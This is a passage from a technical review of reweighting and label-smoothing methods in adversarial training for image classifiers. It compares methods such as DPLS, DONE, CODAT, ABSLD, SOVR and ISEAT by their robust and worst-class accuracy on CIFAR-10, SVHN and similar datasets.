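Softening a label lowers the target probability for the true class, while reducing an example's weight only shrinks its gradient. With a weight of $w_i$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the true class's logit is $w_i(p_y - 1)$, so a small weight slows training on the example but still pushes the probability $p_y$ towards 1. With a smoothed label whose target is $\lambda_i$, the derivative is $p_y - \lambda_i$, which is zero when the probability reaches the target and changes sign beyond it. For an attacked image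 with a probability of 0.3 and a target of 0.5, the derivative has a magnitude of 0.2, compared with 0.7 for an unsmoothed label at full weight. At a probability of 0.5 it is zero, so the loss doesn't push the network to memorise the image.

Lee and colleagues compared this with three alternatives on the same network:

| Treatment of hard images | Adversarial training, natural | Adversarial training, A³ | TRADES, natural | TRADES, A³ |
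|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% | 85.66% | 54.08% |
| Hardest 10% removed | 86.44% | 52.56% | 84.07% | 54.64% |
| Equal smoothing for all images | 86.96% | 51.99% | 86.32% | 54.02% |
| Less weight for harder images | 86.10% | 53.20% | 84.63% | 54.88% |
| DPLS | 87.13% | 54.03% | 85.36% | 55.19% |

The third row is the kind of control that the tests of VIR lacked. It spreads about the same average amount of smoothing as DPLS evenly across all images, and it adds almost nothing. The benefit of DPLS must therefore come from giving the smoothing to the hard images.

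The fourth row contrasts most directly with GAIRAT and MAIL because it only reverses the weights. Robust accuracy rises by 1.4 points with adversarial training and 0.8 with TRADES, while natural accuracy falls by about a point. Softer labels raise robust accuracy further, with almost no loss of natural accuracy. Lee and colleagues don't report how much these figures vary between runs. The 0.8-point gain would be weak evidence on its own, but all eight combinations of dataset and training method that they tried with DPLS improved under A³.

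The results with TRADES are puzzling because opposite weightings both helped. MAIL-TRADES and VIR-TRADES put a larger penalty on vulnerable images and gained robustness under AutoAttack, while Lee and colleagues put a smaller penalty on hard ones and gained too. DPLS with TRADES also reduces the penalty on hard images, and softens only the labels in the natural loss. VIR-TRADES used a stronger overall penalty, which may account for most of its gain, but the gain from MAIL-TRADES is harder to dismiss.

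The gains on CIFAR-10 look real. With adversarial training, accuracy under the Margin Decomposition attack rose from 51.93% to 54.07%, almost exactly as it did under A³. Under RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted labels, it rose from 61.13% to 62.14%. The five harder classes gained 3.5 points and the five easier ones gained 1.0, so DPLS doesn't raise the average by sacrificing accuracy on harder classes such as cats.

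The SVHN result warrants more caution. Accuracy rose from 52.88% to 76.53% under PGD, but only from 35.20% to 42.01% under A³. The 34-point gap between the two attacks suggests gradient masking, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the result resembles it. Their baseline was also weak, since Fakorede and colleagues reached 45.94% under AutoAttack with a smaller network and no smoothing.

The benefit of DPLS shrinks as the training gets better. DPLS added about half a point to adversarial weight perturbation, and about the same to a method that uses a million synthetic images, which reached 57.81%. This would be expected if DPLS mainly prevents overfitting, because more data also reduces overfitting.

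Liu and colleagues also found that giving hard examples less weight improves robustness, though softening the labels improves it more. They weighted each example by the probability that the network currently gives to the true class of the attacked image, rescaled within each batch. They tested this in fast adversarial training, which saves computation by taking one attack step per epoch, starting from the previous epoch's perturbation. On a wide network, the weighting raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.48% to 46.15%. A soft target, combining one-tenth of the true label with nine-tenths of a running average of the network's past outputs, raised it to 51.17%.

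Giving hard images less weight produced smaller gains when a robust network was fine-tuned on 500,000 extra images. After five epochs, accuracy was 56.41%, compared with 55.49% with equal weights. A model had labelled the extra images, so some labels were surely wrong, and the weighting would have reduced the influence of many of the mislabelled images.

The same weights failed completely when Lee and colleagues tried them in standard adversarial training. Natural accuracy fell to 25.91% and robust accuracy to 21.93%. A little algebra suggests why. If training treats the weight as a constant, then

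$$p_y \,\nabla_\theta(-\log p_y) = -\nabla_\theta\, p_y$$

so, apart from the rescaling, each image contributes the gradient of $1 - p_y$ instead of that of the cross-entropy. The derivative with respect to the true class's logit shrinks to $p_y(1-p_y)$ in size. For an image with a probability of 0.05, that is 0.05 instead of 0.95.

Images that the network can't yet classify therefore have almost no influence on its training, while those it learns first gain weight. This would explain a network that ends up recognising only a few classes. The fast training of Liu and colleagues avoided this collapse, so it isn't inevitable. A score averaged over 90 epochs is less risky because the network has seen every image at full weight before any image is reweighted.

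None of these experiments shows that images near the decision boundary should count for less, because they either compare the easiest images with the hardest or use weights that fall steadily from one end of the difficulty ranking to the other. A weight function that rises towards the boundary and falls again for images that stay misclassified would fit most of the evidence, including the GAIRAT paper's warning about possible outliers.

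### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* also gives less weight to images with a high loss, but for a different purpose, which is to improve probabilistic robustness, the chance that a classifier is still right after a random perturbation of the image. Withstanding random perturbations is much easier than withstanding the worst one. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-18 that fails on every image under PGD withstands about half of the random perturbations at the smallest scale tested.

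The method replaces PGD with Langevin sampling, which adds random noise at every step and discourages large changes with a penalty instead of a fixed limit. It also weights each image in a batch in proportion to $e^{-\beta L(x')}$. With the paper's example value of $\beta = 0.001$, the weights are almost equal. An attacked image with a loss of 5 gets only about half a percent less weight than one with a loss of 0.1. For it to get half as much weight, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.14.

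Accuracy under PGD fell sharply. The paper presents this as a consequence of its theory, because the weights penalise extreme adversarial examples. Its own ablation contradicts that explanation. The table gives accuracy under PGD after training with each attack, with and without the weights:

| Dataset and network | PGD | PGD, weighted | Langevin | Langevin, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 45.80% | 45.81% | 32.15% | 32.53% |
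| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-50-2 | 46.54% | 45.11% | 31.99% | 31.94% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 22.48% | 23.42% | 16.84% | 17.50% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-50-2 | 24.04% | 22.74% | 16.92% | 17.26% |

Without any weights, switching from PGD to Langevin sampling lowers accuracy by 6 to 15 points. Adding the weights changes accuracy by less than 1.5 points, sometimes up and sometimes down, so the drop comes from the new sampling.

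The weights seem to improve probabilistic robustness more. At the largest scale of random perturbation, they raised it from 63.98% to 67.12% on CIFAR-100 with the wide network, but with ResNet-18 it stayed at 59.8%. It is hard to see how weights that differ by half a percent could produce a three-point gain. With PGD on the same wide network, adding the weights lowered natural accuracy from 49.55% to 44.87%, which is just as hard to explain.

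Variation between training runs is a more likely cause of both changes. The strangest result in the ablation supports this. Training a wide network on CIFAR-10 with the one-step attack FGSM gave 0.00% accuracy under PGD without the weights and 42.63% with them. FGSM training is known to be unstable and can fail suddenly in one run but not in another. Repeated runs with several values of $\beta$ would show whether the weights have any effect. If the experiments so far all used a value near 0.001, they compared equal weights with almost equal weights.

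## Weights chosen to protect the worst-off inputs or classes

All the weight functions described so far are hand-picked, whether they favour hard images or easy ones. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the hand-picked function with a second adversary. The first adversary still perturbs each image, while the second distributes the training weight over the images to maximise the total loss. The network trains to do well under that worst-case weighting.

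### How the weights follow from the losses

If nothing held it back, the second adversary would put all its weight on the one image with the highest loss. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from equal weights. If $L_i$ is the loss of image $i$ under attack, the adversary solves

$$\max_{w} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i L_i \;-\; r \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \log(n w_i)$$

where the weights can't be negative and add up to 1. The second sum is the KL divergence between the chosen weights and equal weights of $1/n$, and $r$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, shifting a little weight from one image to another can't raise the total. The derivative with respect to $w_i$, which is $L_i - r\log(n w_i) - r$, must therefore be the same for every image. Solving for $w_i$ gives

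$$w_i = \frac{e^{L_i/r}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{L_j/r}}$$

and putting these weights back into the adversary's problem leaves a single training objective:

$$\min_\theta \; r \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{L_i/r}\Big)$$

Take three images with losses of 0.5, 1 and 3, which average 1.5. With $r = 1$, the exponentials are 1.65, 2.72 and 20.09, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.07, 0.11 and 0.82. Other values of $r$ give very different weights:

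| Penalty strength, $r$ | Weight at loss 0.5 | Weight at loss 1 | Weight at loss 3 | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.82 | 2.10 |
| 0.1 | About 0 | About 0 | 1.00 | 2.89 |

With cross-entropy, $e^{L/r}$ equals $p_y(x')^{-1/r}$, so at $r = 1$ the weight is inversely proportional to the true-class probability under attack. Liu and colleagues, who gave hard images less weight, made it directly proportional. The gradient of the objective is exactly $\sum_i w_i \nabla_\theta L_i$, the same as if the weights were constants, so it is correct to block the gradient through hand-made weights.

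### Why the average has no guarantee

The objective is never below the average loss, because the adversary can always choose equal weights, which carry no penalty. If training lowers the objective to 1.6, the average loss is therefore at most 1.6. But the network with the lowest objective may not have the lowest average loss.

A second network with a loss of 1.6 on all three images has a higher average loss than the network above (1.6 against 1.5), but it is the better network by the training objective at $r = 1$ (1.6 against 2.10). The difference in accuracy could be larger than the difference in average loss. A loss of 0.5 means a true-class probability of 0.61, which guarantees a correct prediction. A loss of 1.6 means a probability of 0.20, so the second network could be wrong about every image. The method is meant to penalize large losses more heavily, and only experiments can show whether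 it also improves average robustness.

### Doubly robust adversarial training

Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, applied this objective to individual images. Their method, DONE, is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation contains the solution of another:

$$\min_\theta \; r \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{L(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i^*),\,y_i)/r}\Big) \quad \text{where} \quad \delta_i^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell'(x_i+\delta, y_i; \theta)$$

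The attack loss $\ell'$ can be the negative of the training loss, which gives the usual attack, or something else. Ordinary adversarial training treats the attacked image as fixed when it updates the network. DONE also accounts for how the best perturbation would move as the parameters change. That requires a perturbation that varies smoothly with the parameters, so DONE adds a barrier term that grows without limit near the edge of the budget and keeps the perturbation strictly inside. Each update then takes four steps:

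1. Draw a batch and attack each image for a fixed number of gradient steps.
2. Compute $e^{L/r}$ for each image and its gradient, including the effect of the parameters on the perturbation.
3. Update a running average of $e^{L/r}$, which stands in for the sum over the whole training set.
4. Divide the batch's average gradient by the running average, multiply by $r$, and update the network.

Sow and colleagues prove that this algorithm converges to a stationary point of its objective. The proof assumes that each image has a single best perturbation, which isn't true of real networks, and the theorem doesn't cover robust accuracy.

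$r$ starts at 10, drops to 1 at epoch 40 and to 0.1 for the last ten of 60 epochs, a schedule that replaces a burn-in period. At 0.1 the weights are steeper than GAIRAT's, and an attacked image with a true-class probability of 0.1 gets about ten million times the weight of one at 0.5. Sow and colleagues show some heavily weighted images, which have only part of the object in view or a confusing background, such as a deer with a car behind it. These look much like the hard examples that other researchers remove.

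The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 include three versions of DONE, which differ in how the attack takes its steps:

| Training | Natural accuracy | PGD-20, all classes | PGD-20, three weakest classes | AutoAttack, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 82.10% | 49.29% | 28.35% | 45.22% |
| GAIRAT | 83.22% | 54.81% | 37.45% | 41.10% |
| MAIL | 83.47% | 55.12% | 37.30% | 44.08% |
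| DONE, plain gradient steps | 82.91% | 57.65% | 40.13% | 45.58% |
| DONE, signed steps | 81.68% | 58.71% | 40.27% | 44.41% |
| DONE, Adam optimiser | 82.25% | 58.51% | 40.36% | 44.20% |

Under PGD, DONE seems to improve both the average and the weakest classes by a lot. Under AutoAttack, one version gains 0.36 points and the other two lose about a point, so the average is roughly unchanged. GAIRAT does worse, losing four points, though this is far less than it loses in other groups' experiments, perhaps partly because the training run was shorter. The drop of at least 12 points from PGD to AutoAttack suggests that much of DONE's gain is specific to PGD, as it was for the hand-made weights.

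The result for the weakest classes is hard to interpret because Sow and colleagues measured it only under PGD. GAIRAT gains nine points on the same measure but loses average robustness under AutoAttack. DONE may protect the weakest classes, but confirming this would require testing those classes under AutoAttack.

DONE did better on some other datasets. With the Adam version, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.27% to 49.13% on SVHN and from 32.58% to 34.59% on STL-10, a small set of larger photographs. It stayed level on a set of German traffic signs (57.83% and 57.70%). The SVHN baseline is in line with what Fakorede and colleagues found, so the SVHN gain looks real. The weights may not be the cause, though, because DONE also changes the attack and the gradient. The closest control is a comparison of fast training methods, which doesn't include AutoAttack. Under PGD, a bilevel method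 without weights reached 49.13% and DONE reached 55.17%.

### Weights for whole classes

The second adversary can also assign weights by class, so that every cat image gets the same weight. This directly targets the gap in robustness between classes such as cats and ships, which researchers call a robust fairness problem. It also limits the influence of a single mislabelled image, because that image's loss is averaged with the others in its class.

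Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023), in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, compared prioritizing high-loss classes with prioritizing high-loss images. Their method, class focused online learning (CFOL), keeps a running score for each class, raises it when sampled images of that class have a high loss, and draws more training images from classes with high scores. Half of the sampling is uniform, so with ten classes each one supplies at least 5% of the images. On CIFAR-10, CFOL raised the robust accuracy of the worst class from 23.5% to 32.0% and lowered the average from 51.4% to 50.1%. A similar method with a score for each image left both accuracies almost unchanged, at 23.7% and 51.1%.

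Xu and colleagues had earlier proposed fair robust learning (FRL), which starts from a robust network and limits how far any class's error may exceed the average, typically to five points. Natural error and boundary error have separate limits. Whenever a class exceeds a limit on a validation set, FRL raises that class's weight for that kind of error in proportion to the excess.

With weights alone, FRL raised worst-class accuracy under PGD from 17.3% to 26.7%, while average accuracy fell from 43.6% to 42.4%. To see why the gain wasn't larger, Xu and colleagues raised the weight of the boundary error for deer alone, up to 4.5 times that of other classes. The boundary error for deer fell but the natural error rose, so the higher weight mostly replaced boundary errors with natural ones. When FRL also gave weak classes a larger perturbation budget in training, accuracy rose to 30.5% for the worst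 class and 47.3% on average.

### A formula for class weights

Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, derive class weights from a limit on their distance from equal weights instead of a penalty. They measure the distance by the chi-square divergence, which adds up squared differences. If $R_k$ is the average loss of class $k$ under attack, and $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these losses over $K$ classes, the worst-case weights and the resulting objective are

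$$w_k = \frac{1}{K}\Big(1 + \sqrt{\eta}\,\frac{R_k - \bar{R}}{\sigma}\Big), \qquad \min_\theta \; \bar{R} + \sqrt{\eta}\,\sigma$$

The constant $\eta$ is the largest distance allowed. For three classes with losses of 0.5, 1 and 3 and $\eta = 0.3$, the weights are 0.16, 0.25 and 0.59, much milder than the exponential weights at $r = 1$. (According to Zhi and colleagues, *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) uses the KL divergence for class weights.)

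The formula depends only on how many standard deviations each class's loss is from the mean, so losses of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.05 give the same weights as 0.5, 1 and 3. The exponential formula with $r = 1$ would give the three classes with nearly equal losses about a third of the weight each. Zhi and colleagues compute class losses from batches of 128 images, or about 13 per class, so some of the differences that determine the weights must be noise.

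The weights can also become negative, because the formula doesn't enforce the rule against negative weights. With $\eta = 0.8$, the setting for the wide network, this happens to any class whose loss is more than 1.12 standard deviations below the mean. Training would then raise the loss of that class. Zhi and colleagues don't discuss this, though it would be one way to make the classes more equal by making the strongest ones worse.

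### Average and worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack

Class weights have had better tests than DONE, because two groups measured both quantities under AutoAttack. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the second group's results. The table gives both groups' results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. CODAT is Zhi and colleagues' method, and *WAT* (2023) updates class weights much as CFOL does. The version of FRL in the table includes the larger budgets.

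| Training | Zhi and colleagues, average | Zhi and colleagues, worst class | Zhao and colleagues, average | Zhao and colleagues, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 47.01% | 18.80% | 46.44% | 16.80% |
| TRADES | 49.52% | 24.50% | 48.17% | 25.90% |
| FRL | 46.09% | 26.40% | 46.54% | 28.10% |
| CFOL | 43.01% | 22.10% | not tested | not tested |
| WAT | 46.80% | 30.90% | 45.97% | 29.50% |
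| CODAT | 46.57% | 32.30% | not tested | not tested |

Compared with ordinary adversarial training, WAT and CODAT raise worst-class accuracy by 12 to 14 points and lower average accuracy by half a point or less. Under AutoAttack, this is much better than any weighting of individual images has achieved on this dataset. A likely reason is that class weights are mild and every class contains easy images, so easy images as a group always keep substantial weight in training. CFOL is the exception, with a worst-class accuracy of 32.3% under PGD-100 but only 22.1% under AutoAttack, and a four-point drop in average accuracy.

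CODAT's drop in average accuracy is larger when measured against TRADES, which improves both average and worst-class accuracy without class weights. Compared with TRADES, CODAT scores 7.8 points higher on the worst class and 3.0 points lower on average. Its natural accuracy is 80.62%, about three points below that of ordinary adversarial training.

The drop in the average also varies between datasets. On SVHN, CODAT raised the worst class from 31.93% to 38.55% and lowered the average by one point. On STL-10, the worst class rose from 5.75% to 13.25%, but the average fell from 33.88% to 29.54%. With the wide network on CIFAR-10, CODAT seems to improve both, from 22.3% to 33.4% for the worst class and from 47.51% to 50.16% on average. But that baseline is weak, more than four points below the one in Fakorede and colleagues' experiments.

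The clearest evidence of a trade-off between average and worst-class accuracy comes from varying $\eta$ from 0.1 to 2.0. As the weights gained more freedom, average robust accuracy fell steadily, while worst-class accuracy rose at first and then fell too.

Zhi and colleagues measure the trade-off between worst-class and average accuracy with the fairness elasticity coefficient, which is above 1 when the worst class's accuracy rises by a larger proportion than the average falls. The measure is generous because the worst class starts with such low accuracy. A network with 28.2% accuracy in every class would score above 1 against their ordinary network, even though its average accuracy would be 19 points lower.

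Small differences between methods are also less reliable for the worst class than for the average, because each class has fewer test images. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so an accuracy near 30% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 test images per class, CODAT's improvement from 1% to 2% is a difference of one correctly classified image.

### Whether robustness and fairness conflict

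Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, argue that the conflict is more general and doesn't depend on weights. They trained networks with budgets from 4/255 to 16/255 and tested them at 16/255 or more, at least twice the usual budget. Larger training budgets raised the average and also the variance between classes. For ResNet-50 under a one-step attack at 16/255, the results were:

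| Training budget | Average | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 28.89% | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% |
| 16/255 | 41.26% | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% |

Here the average rose by 12 points, while the two weakest of these classes each lost about four points. Average robustness was clearly gained by sacrificing the robustness of vulnerable classes, at least under this weak attack.

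The variance is less convincing evidence because it has to be small when accuracy is near zero in every class. Under PGD-20, the same change of budget raised the average from 3.3% to 23.9% and the standard deviation between classes from about 2.6 to 12.4 points, so the spread shrank relative to the average. Ma and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack, so it is uncertain how far the pattern holds under stronger attacks.

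Their remedy adds the variance of the class losses to the training objective, which amounts to giving each class a weight that rises linearly with its loss. For ResNet-18 trained at 16/255, this lowered the variance between classes under PGD-20 by 17%. The effect is small, since the standard deviation fell only from about 11.3 to 10.3 points, but it apparently didn't reduce average accuracy, which went from 22.50% to 22.79%. They don't give worst-class accuracy for this method.

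### Changing the labels instead of the weights

Zhao and colleagues think that adjusting labels works better than adjusting weights. Their method, anti-bias soft label distillation (ABSLD), trains a small network, the student, to match the probabilities of a larger robust network, the teacher. It divides the teacher's logits by a temperature that differs between classes. If the teacher's logits for two classes are 2 and 1, the first class gets a probability of 0.88 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.73 at 1, and 0.55 at 5. After each epoch, ABSLD lowers the temperature for classes with above-average loss, which sharpens their labels, and raises it for the rest.

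They compared this with a method that uses the same teacher and the same basic settings but reweights classes. These are the results under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation alone | 51.25% | 25.5% |
| Class weights | 50.69% | 25.4% |
| Class-dependent labels (ABSLD) | 50.25% | 31.0% |
| Class-dependent labels and weights | 49.96% | 31.8% |
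| Labels, weights and larger budgets for weak classes | 49.17% | 35.0% |
| No teacher, equal label smoothing | 47.16% | 18.0% |
| No teacher, class-dependent labels | 46.09% | 25.7% |

The class weights lowered average accuracy by half a point and did not improve accuracy on the worst class. Changing the labels lowered the average by one point but raised worst-class accuracy by 5.5 points. Each further addition raised worst-class accuracy and lowered the average, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off remains.

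The two methods differ in how they measure vulnerability as well as in whether they adjust weights or labels. The weights depend on the least number of PGD steps needed to fool the model, while the temperatures depend on each class's loss. Zhao and colleagues used loss-based weights only together with the new labels. A run with those weights alone would help show whether the difference in results comes from the labels or from the measure of vulnerability.

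Without a teacher, weights seem to work at least as well as class-dependent labels. In the same paper, WAT reached 29.5% for the worst class and 45.97% on average, compared with 25.7% and 46.09% for class-dependent labels. Much of ABSLD's strength therefore comes from the teacher, which also explains most of its lead in average robustness over methods without one.

ABSLD improves the weak classes by sharpening their labels, while Lee and colleagues improve them by softening the labels of hard images. These findings are compatible if the network can learn most images in a weak class. Sharper labels would then help with most cat images, for example, while softer labels would still suit the few hardest ones.

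## Using vulnerability to change the attack, the loss or the data

Besides setting a weight or a label, a vulnerability measure can determine how far the attack may move an input, which loss the network trains on, or whether to attack the input at all. Some of these methods raise accuracy under AutoAttack by two or three points, a gain that weighting the adversarial loss has rarely achieved. The methods differ on whether to put more or less pressure on vulnerable inputs.

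### Larger budgets for safer inputs

In their 2024 paper, Fakorede and colleagues vary the perturbation budget during training. They compute each image's natural probabilistic margin and set its budget to

$$\varepsilon_i = \varepsilon\, e^{\alpha\,\mathrm{PM}^{\mathrm{nat}}_i}$$

with $\varepsilon$ = 8/255. For ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 they use $\alpha = 0.58$. An image on the decision boundary then keeps the usual budget, a confidently misclassified one gets 4.5/255, and a confidently correct one gets 14.3/255. The margin needs only one forward pass, so the method doesn't have to attack an image once to measure it and again to train on it.

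The idea is based on their theorem that PGD raises the loss least on inputs whose natural loss is low. A larger budget strengthens the attack on those inputs, so they contribute more to training. In the two-class example with natural margins of 4, 1 and −3, the safe input's share of total influence rises from 6% to 17%, and the misclassified input's share falls from 54% to 45%. The effect resembles a mild shift of weight towards safe inputs, the opposite of what GAIRAT does.

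Accuracy under AutoAttack rose on every dataset they tried:

| Network, data and training | Natural, fixed budget | AutoAttack, fixed budget | Natural, margin-based budget | AutoAttack, margin-based budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 84.10% | 47.95% | 83.78% | 49.96% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 86.21% | 51.92% | 86.82% | 54.16% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.70% | 53.06% | 86.09% | 54.38% |
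| ResNet-18, SVHN | 92.27% | 45.94% | 91.45% | 49.73% |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 48.83% | 17.91% | 51.21% | 19.75% |

The wide network also gained one point under Square Attack and two under SPSA, neither of which uses the network's gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gains.

The runs with varying budgets differ from the baseline in another way too. Large budgets make the loss hard to optimise early in training, so the first 80 of 110 epochs use a budget of only 4/255. The paper has no run with this warm-up and a fixed budget of 8/255 afterwards, but its test of different values of $\alpha$ comes close. At $\alpha = 0.1$, every budget is between 7.2/255 and 8.8/255. These are the results for the wide network:

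| Training | Possible budgets after epoch 80 | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, no warm-up | 8/255 | 86.21% | 51.92% |
| Warm-up, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 7.2/255 to 8.8/255 | 88.93% | 51.67% |
| Warm-up, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 5.9/255 to 10.8/255 | 88.29% | 52.58% |
| Warm-up, $\alpha = 0.58$ | 4.5/255 to 14.3/255 | 86.82% | 54.16% |
| Warm-up, $\alpha = 1.2$ | 2.4/255 to 26.6/255 | 83.75% | 53.50% |

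The warm-up alone seems to add nearly three points of natural accuracy and no robustness. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.58 then lowers natural accuracy by about two points and raises robustness by two and a half. With TRADES, the run at $\alpha = 0.1$ already reached 53.76% under AutoAttack, so about half of the TRADES gain came before the budgets differed much.

The remaining difference could still come from a larger average budget. Most training images have positive margins, so most budgets grow as $\alpha$ rises. A fixed budget of 10/255 or 11/255 after the same warm-up might produce a similar trade-off, but Fakorede and colleagues didn't test one.

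Their second measure makes this explanation more likely. It replaces the margin with

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k - p_y)^2}$$

which is never negative, so no image gets less than 8/255. It is also an odd measure of safety. An image with equal probabilities for all ten classes keeps a budget of 8/255, while one that the network assigns to a wrong class with complete confidence gets 9.7/255. Yet this version reached 54.08% under AutoAttack on the wide network, almost the same as the margin version. Smaller budgets for vulnerable images are therefore not what makes the method work.

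Going much further in that direction reduces robustness. Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) perturbs each correctly classified image just enough to change the prediction, and trains on misclassified images unperturbed. Correctly classified images close to the decision boundary therefore get very weak attacks. In the experiments of Kanai and colleagues, MMA raised the wide network's natural accuracy from 85.6% to 87.8% but lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.9% to 43.1%.

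Li and Spratling (2023), in *Improved Adversarial Training Through Adaptive Instance-wise Loss Smoothing*, reject attacking safe inputs harder. They took the direction that PGD found for each training image and moved the image further along it. About half of the images kept their predicted class at twice the usual budget. About 14% kept it at roughly 33 times the budget, which made them unrecognisable to a person. They conclude that adversarial training already protects these images too much.

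However, they followed only one direction per image, and for some of these images the loss even fell along that direction. A fresh attack with a larger budget might find a better direction and fool the network much sooner. The later gains from larger budgets also suggest that the network can still learn something useful from safe images.

### A different loss for small margins

The experiments of Kanai and colleagues showed that GAIRAT and MAIL shrink the logit margins of easy images without enlarging those of vulnerable ones. Their remedy, SOVR (switching one-versus-the-rest), finds the images in each batch with the smallest logit margins under attack and changes their loss. The two losses are

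$$L_{\mathrm{CE}} = -z_y + \log\sum_k e^{z_k}, \qquad L_{\mathrm{OVR}} = -z_y + \sum_k \log(1+e^{z_k})$$

Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits. The one-versus-the-rest loss (OVR) treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so it pushes the true logit up and every other logit down independently.

Suppose training could change one image's logits directly, starting from zero. With cross-entropy, the gradient on the margin $m$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $e^{-m}$, so after a long time $t$ the margin is about $\log(Kwt)$, where $w$ is the image's weight. With OVR, the true logit grows like $\log(wt)$ and each other logit falls at the same rate, so the margin is about $2\log(wt)$. Multiplying the cross-entropy by ten therefore adds only 2.3 to the eventual margin, while switching to OVR roughly doubles it. In real adversarial training, the average margin with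 OVR was 1.56 to 1.87 times as large as with cross-entropy, which is close to the predicted factor of two given how simple the model is.

On CIFAR-10 with the small network, SOVR applies the OVR loss to 40% of each batch and multiplies that loss by 0.4. This factor complicates the description of SOVR as a method that focuses on vulnerable images. When all ten logits are zero, unscaled OVR and cross-entropy increase the true class's margin at the same rate, so scaled OVR increases it at only 0.4 times the rate of cross-entropy. The same is roughly true for a confidently misclassified image. If all the other classes have equal logits, scaled OVR increases the margin faster than cross-entropy only once the margin exceeds about 5. SOVR therefore has a weaker effect than cross-entropy on hard images at first, but keeps increasing their margins for longer once the network has learned them.

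Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.0% to 49.4% on the small network and from 51.9% to 53.1% on WideResNet-34-10. Natural accuracy rose from 81.6% to 81.9% on the small network and fell from 85.6% to 85.0% on the wide one. The gain under AutoAttack was larger on SVHN, at 2.9 points, and smaller on CIFAR-100, at 0.6. Under PGD-100, the small network's accuracy fell by 1.6 points, the reverse of the pattern with GAIRAT. EWAT, which adds cross-entropy weight to images with uncertain predictions and never reduces a weight below 1, scored 48.2% under AutoAttack on the small network and 51.6% on the wide one, about the same as no weighting.

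Choosing images by their margins seems to help. When Kanai and colleagues varied the share of images trained with the OVR loss, robust accuracy was highest at 40%. Using OVR for every image increased the margins further but also increased overfitting. The choice matters less in stronger training setups. When they combined OVR with TRADES and adversarial weight perturbation, their tuned setting used OVR for every image, so it did not depend on any measure of vulnerability. Accuracy under AutoAttack still rose from 55.6% to 56.4%.

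### Stronger smoothing for vulnerable inputs

Li and Spratling give more emphasis to vulnerable images but leave the adversarial loss at full weight. They measure how much the attack increases the loss on each image. In an ordinary adversarially trained network, this increase was at least 1 for 12.4% of the training images and zero or less for 12.1%, and both groups grew during training. They argue that training lowers the average loss partly at the expense of some images, and that this unevenness contributes to robust overfitting.

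Their method, ISEAT (instance-adaptive smoothness enhanced adversarial training), penalises the change in an image's logits:

$$L(x_i';\theta+v) + \lambda\, w_i\, \big\|z(x_i';\theta+v) - z(x_i;\theta)\big\|_2^2, \qquad w_i = 1 - \frac{r_i}{m}$$

$v$ is the change to the parameters from adversarial weight perturbation. The rank $r_i$ runs from 0 for the image in the batch with the largest increase in loss to $m-1$ for the one with the smallest. In a batch of 128, the weights fall in equal steps from 1 to 0.008. Using ranks keeps the total strength of the penalty constant even when the increases in loss become smaller late in training, and it prevents a few extreme values from dominating the batch.

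On WideResNet-34-10, ISEAT raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.42% to 56.54% and left natural accuracy at about 86%. The gain was 6.6 points on SVHN, where natural accuracy rose slightly, and 3.1 points on CIFAR-100, where natural accuracy fell by three points. Training took about 18% longer.

The ablation shows how little of this depends on the ranking. Li and Spratling started from one adversarially trained network and fine-tuned it with different versions of the method:

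| Training | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 85.90% | 53.42% |
| Weight perturbation alone | 86.04% | 55.26% |
| Both parts, equal penalty for every image | 85.15% | 56.20% |
| Both parts, penalty on the most vulnerable 10% | 85.53% | 56.36% |
| Both parts, penalty by rank | 85.63% | 56.46% |

Equal smoothing gives 2.78 of the 3.04 points. The ranking adds the other 0.26, which is not much more than the variation between runs, and raises natural accuracy by half a point. Even these gains may partly reflect a weaker penalty, because the ranked weights average about 0.5. If the equal version used a weight of 1 and the same $\lambda$, its total penalty was about twice as strong, which would also explain its lower natural accuracy.

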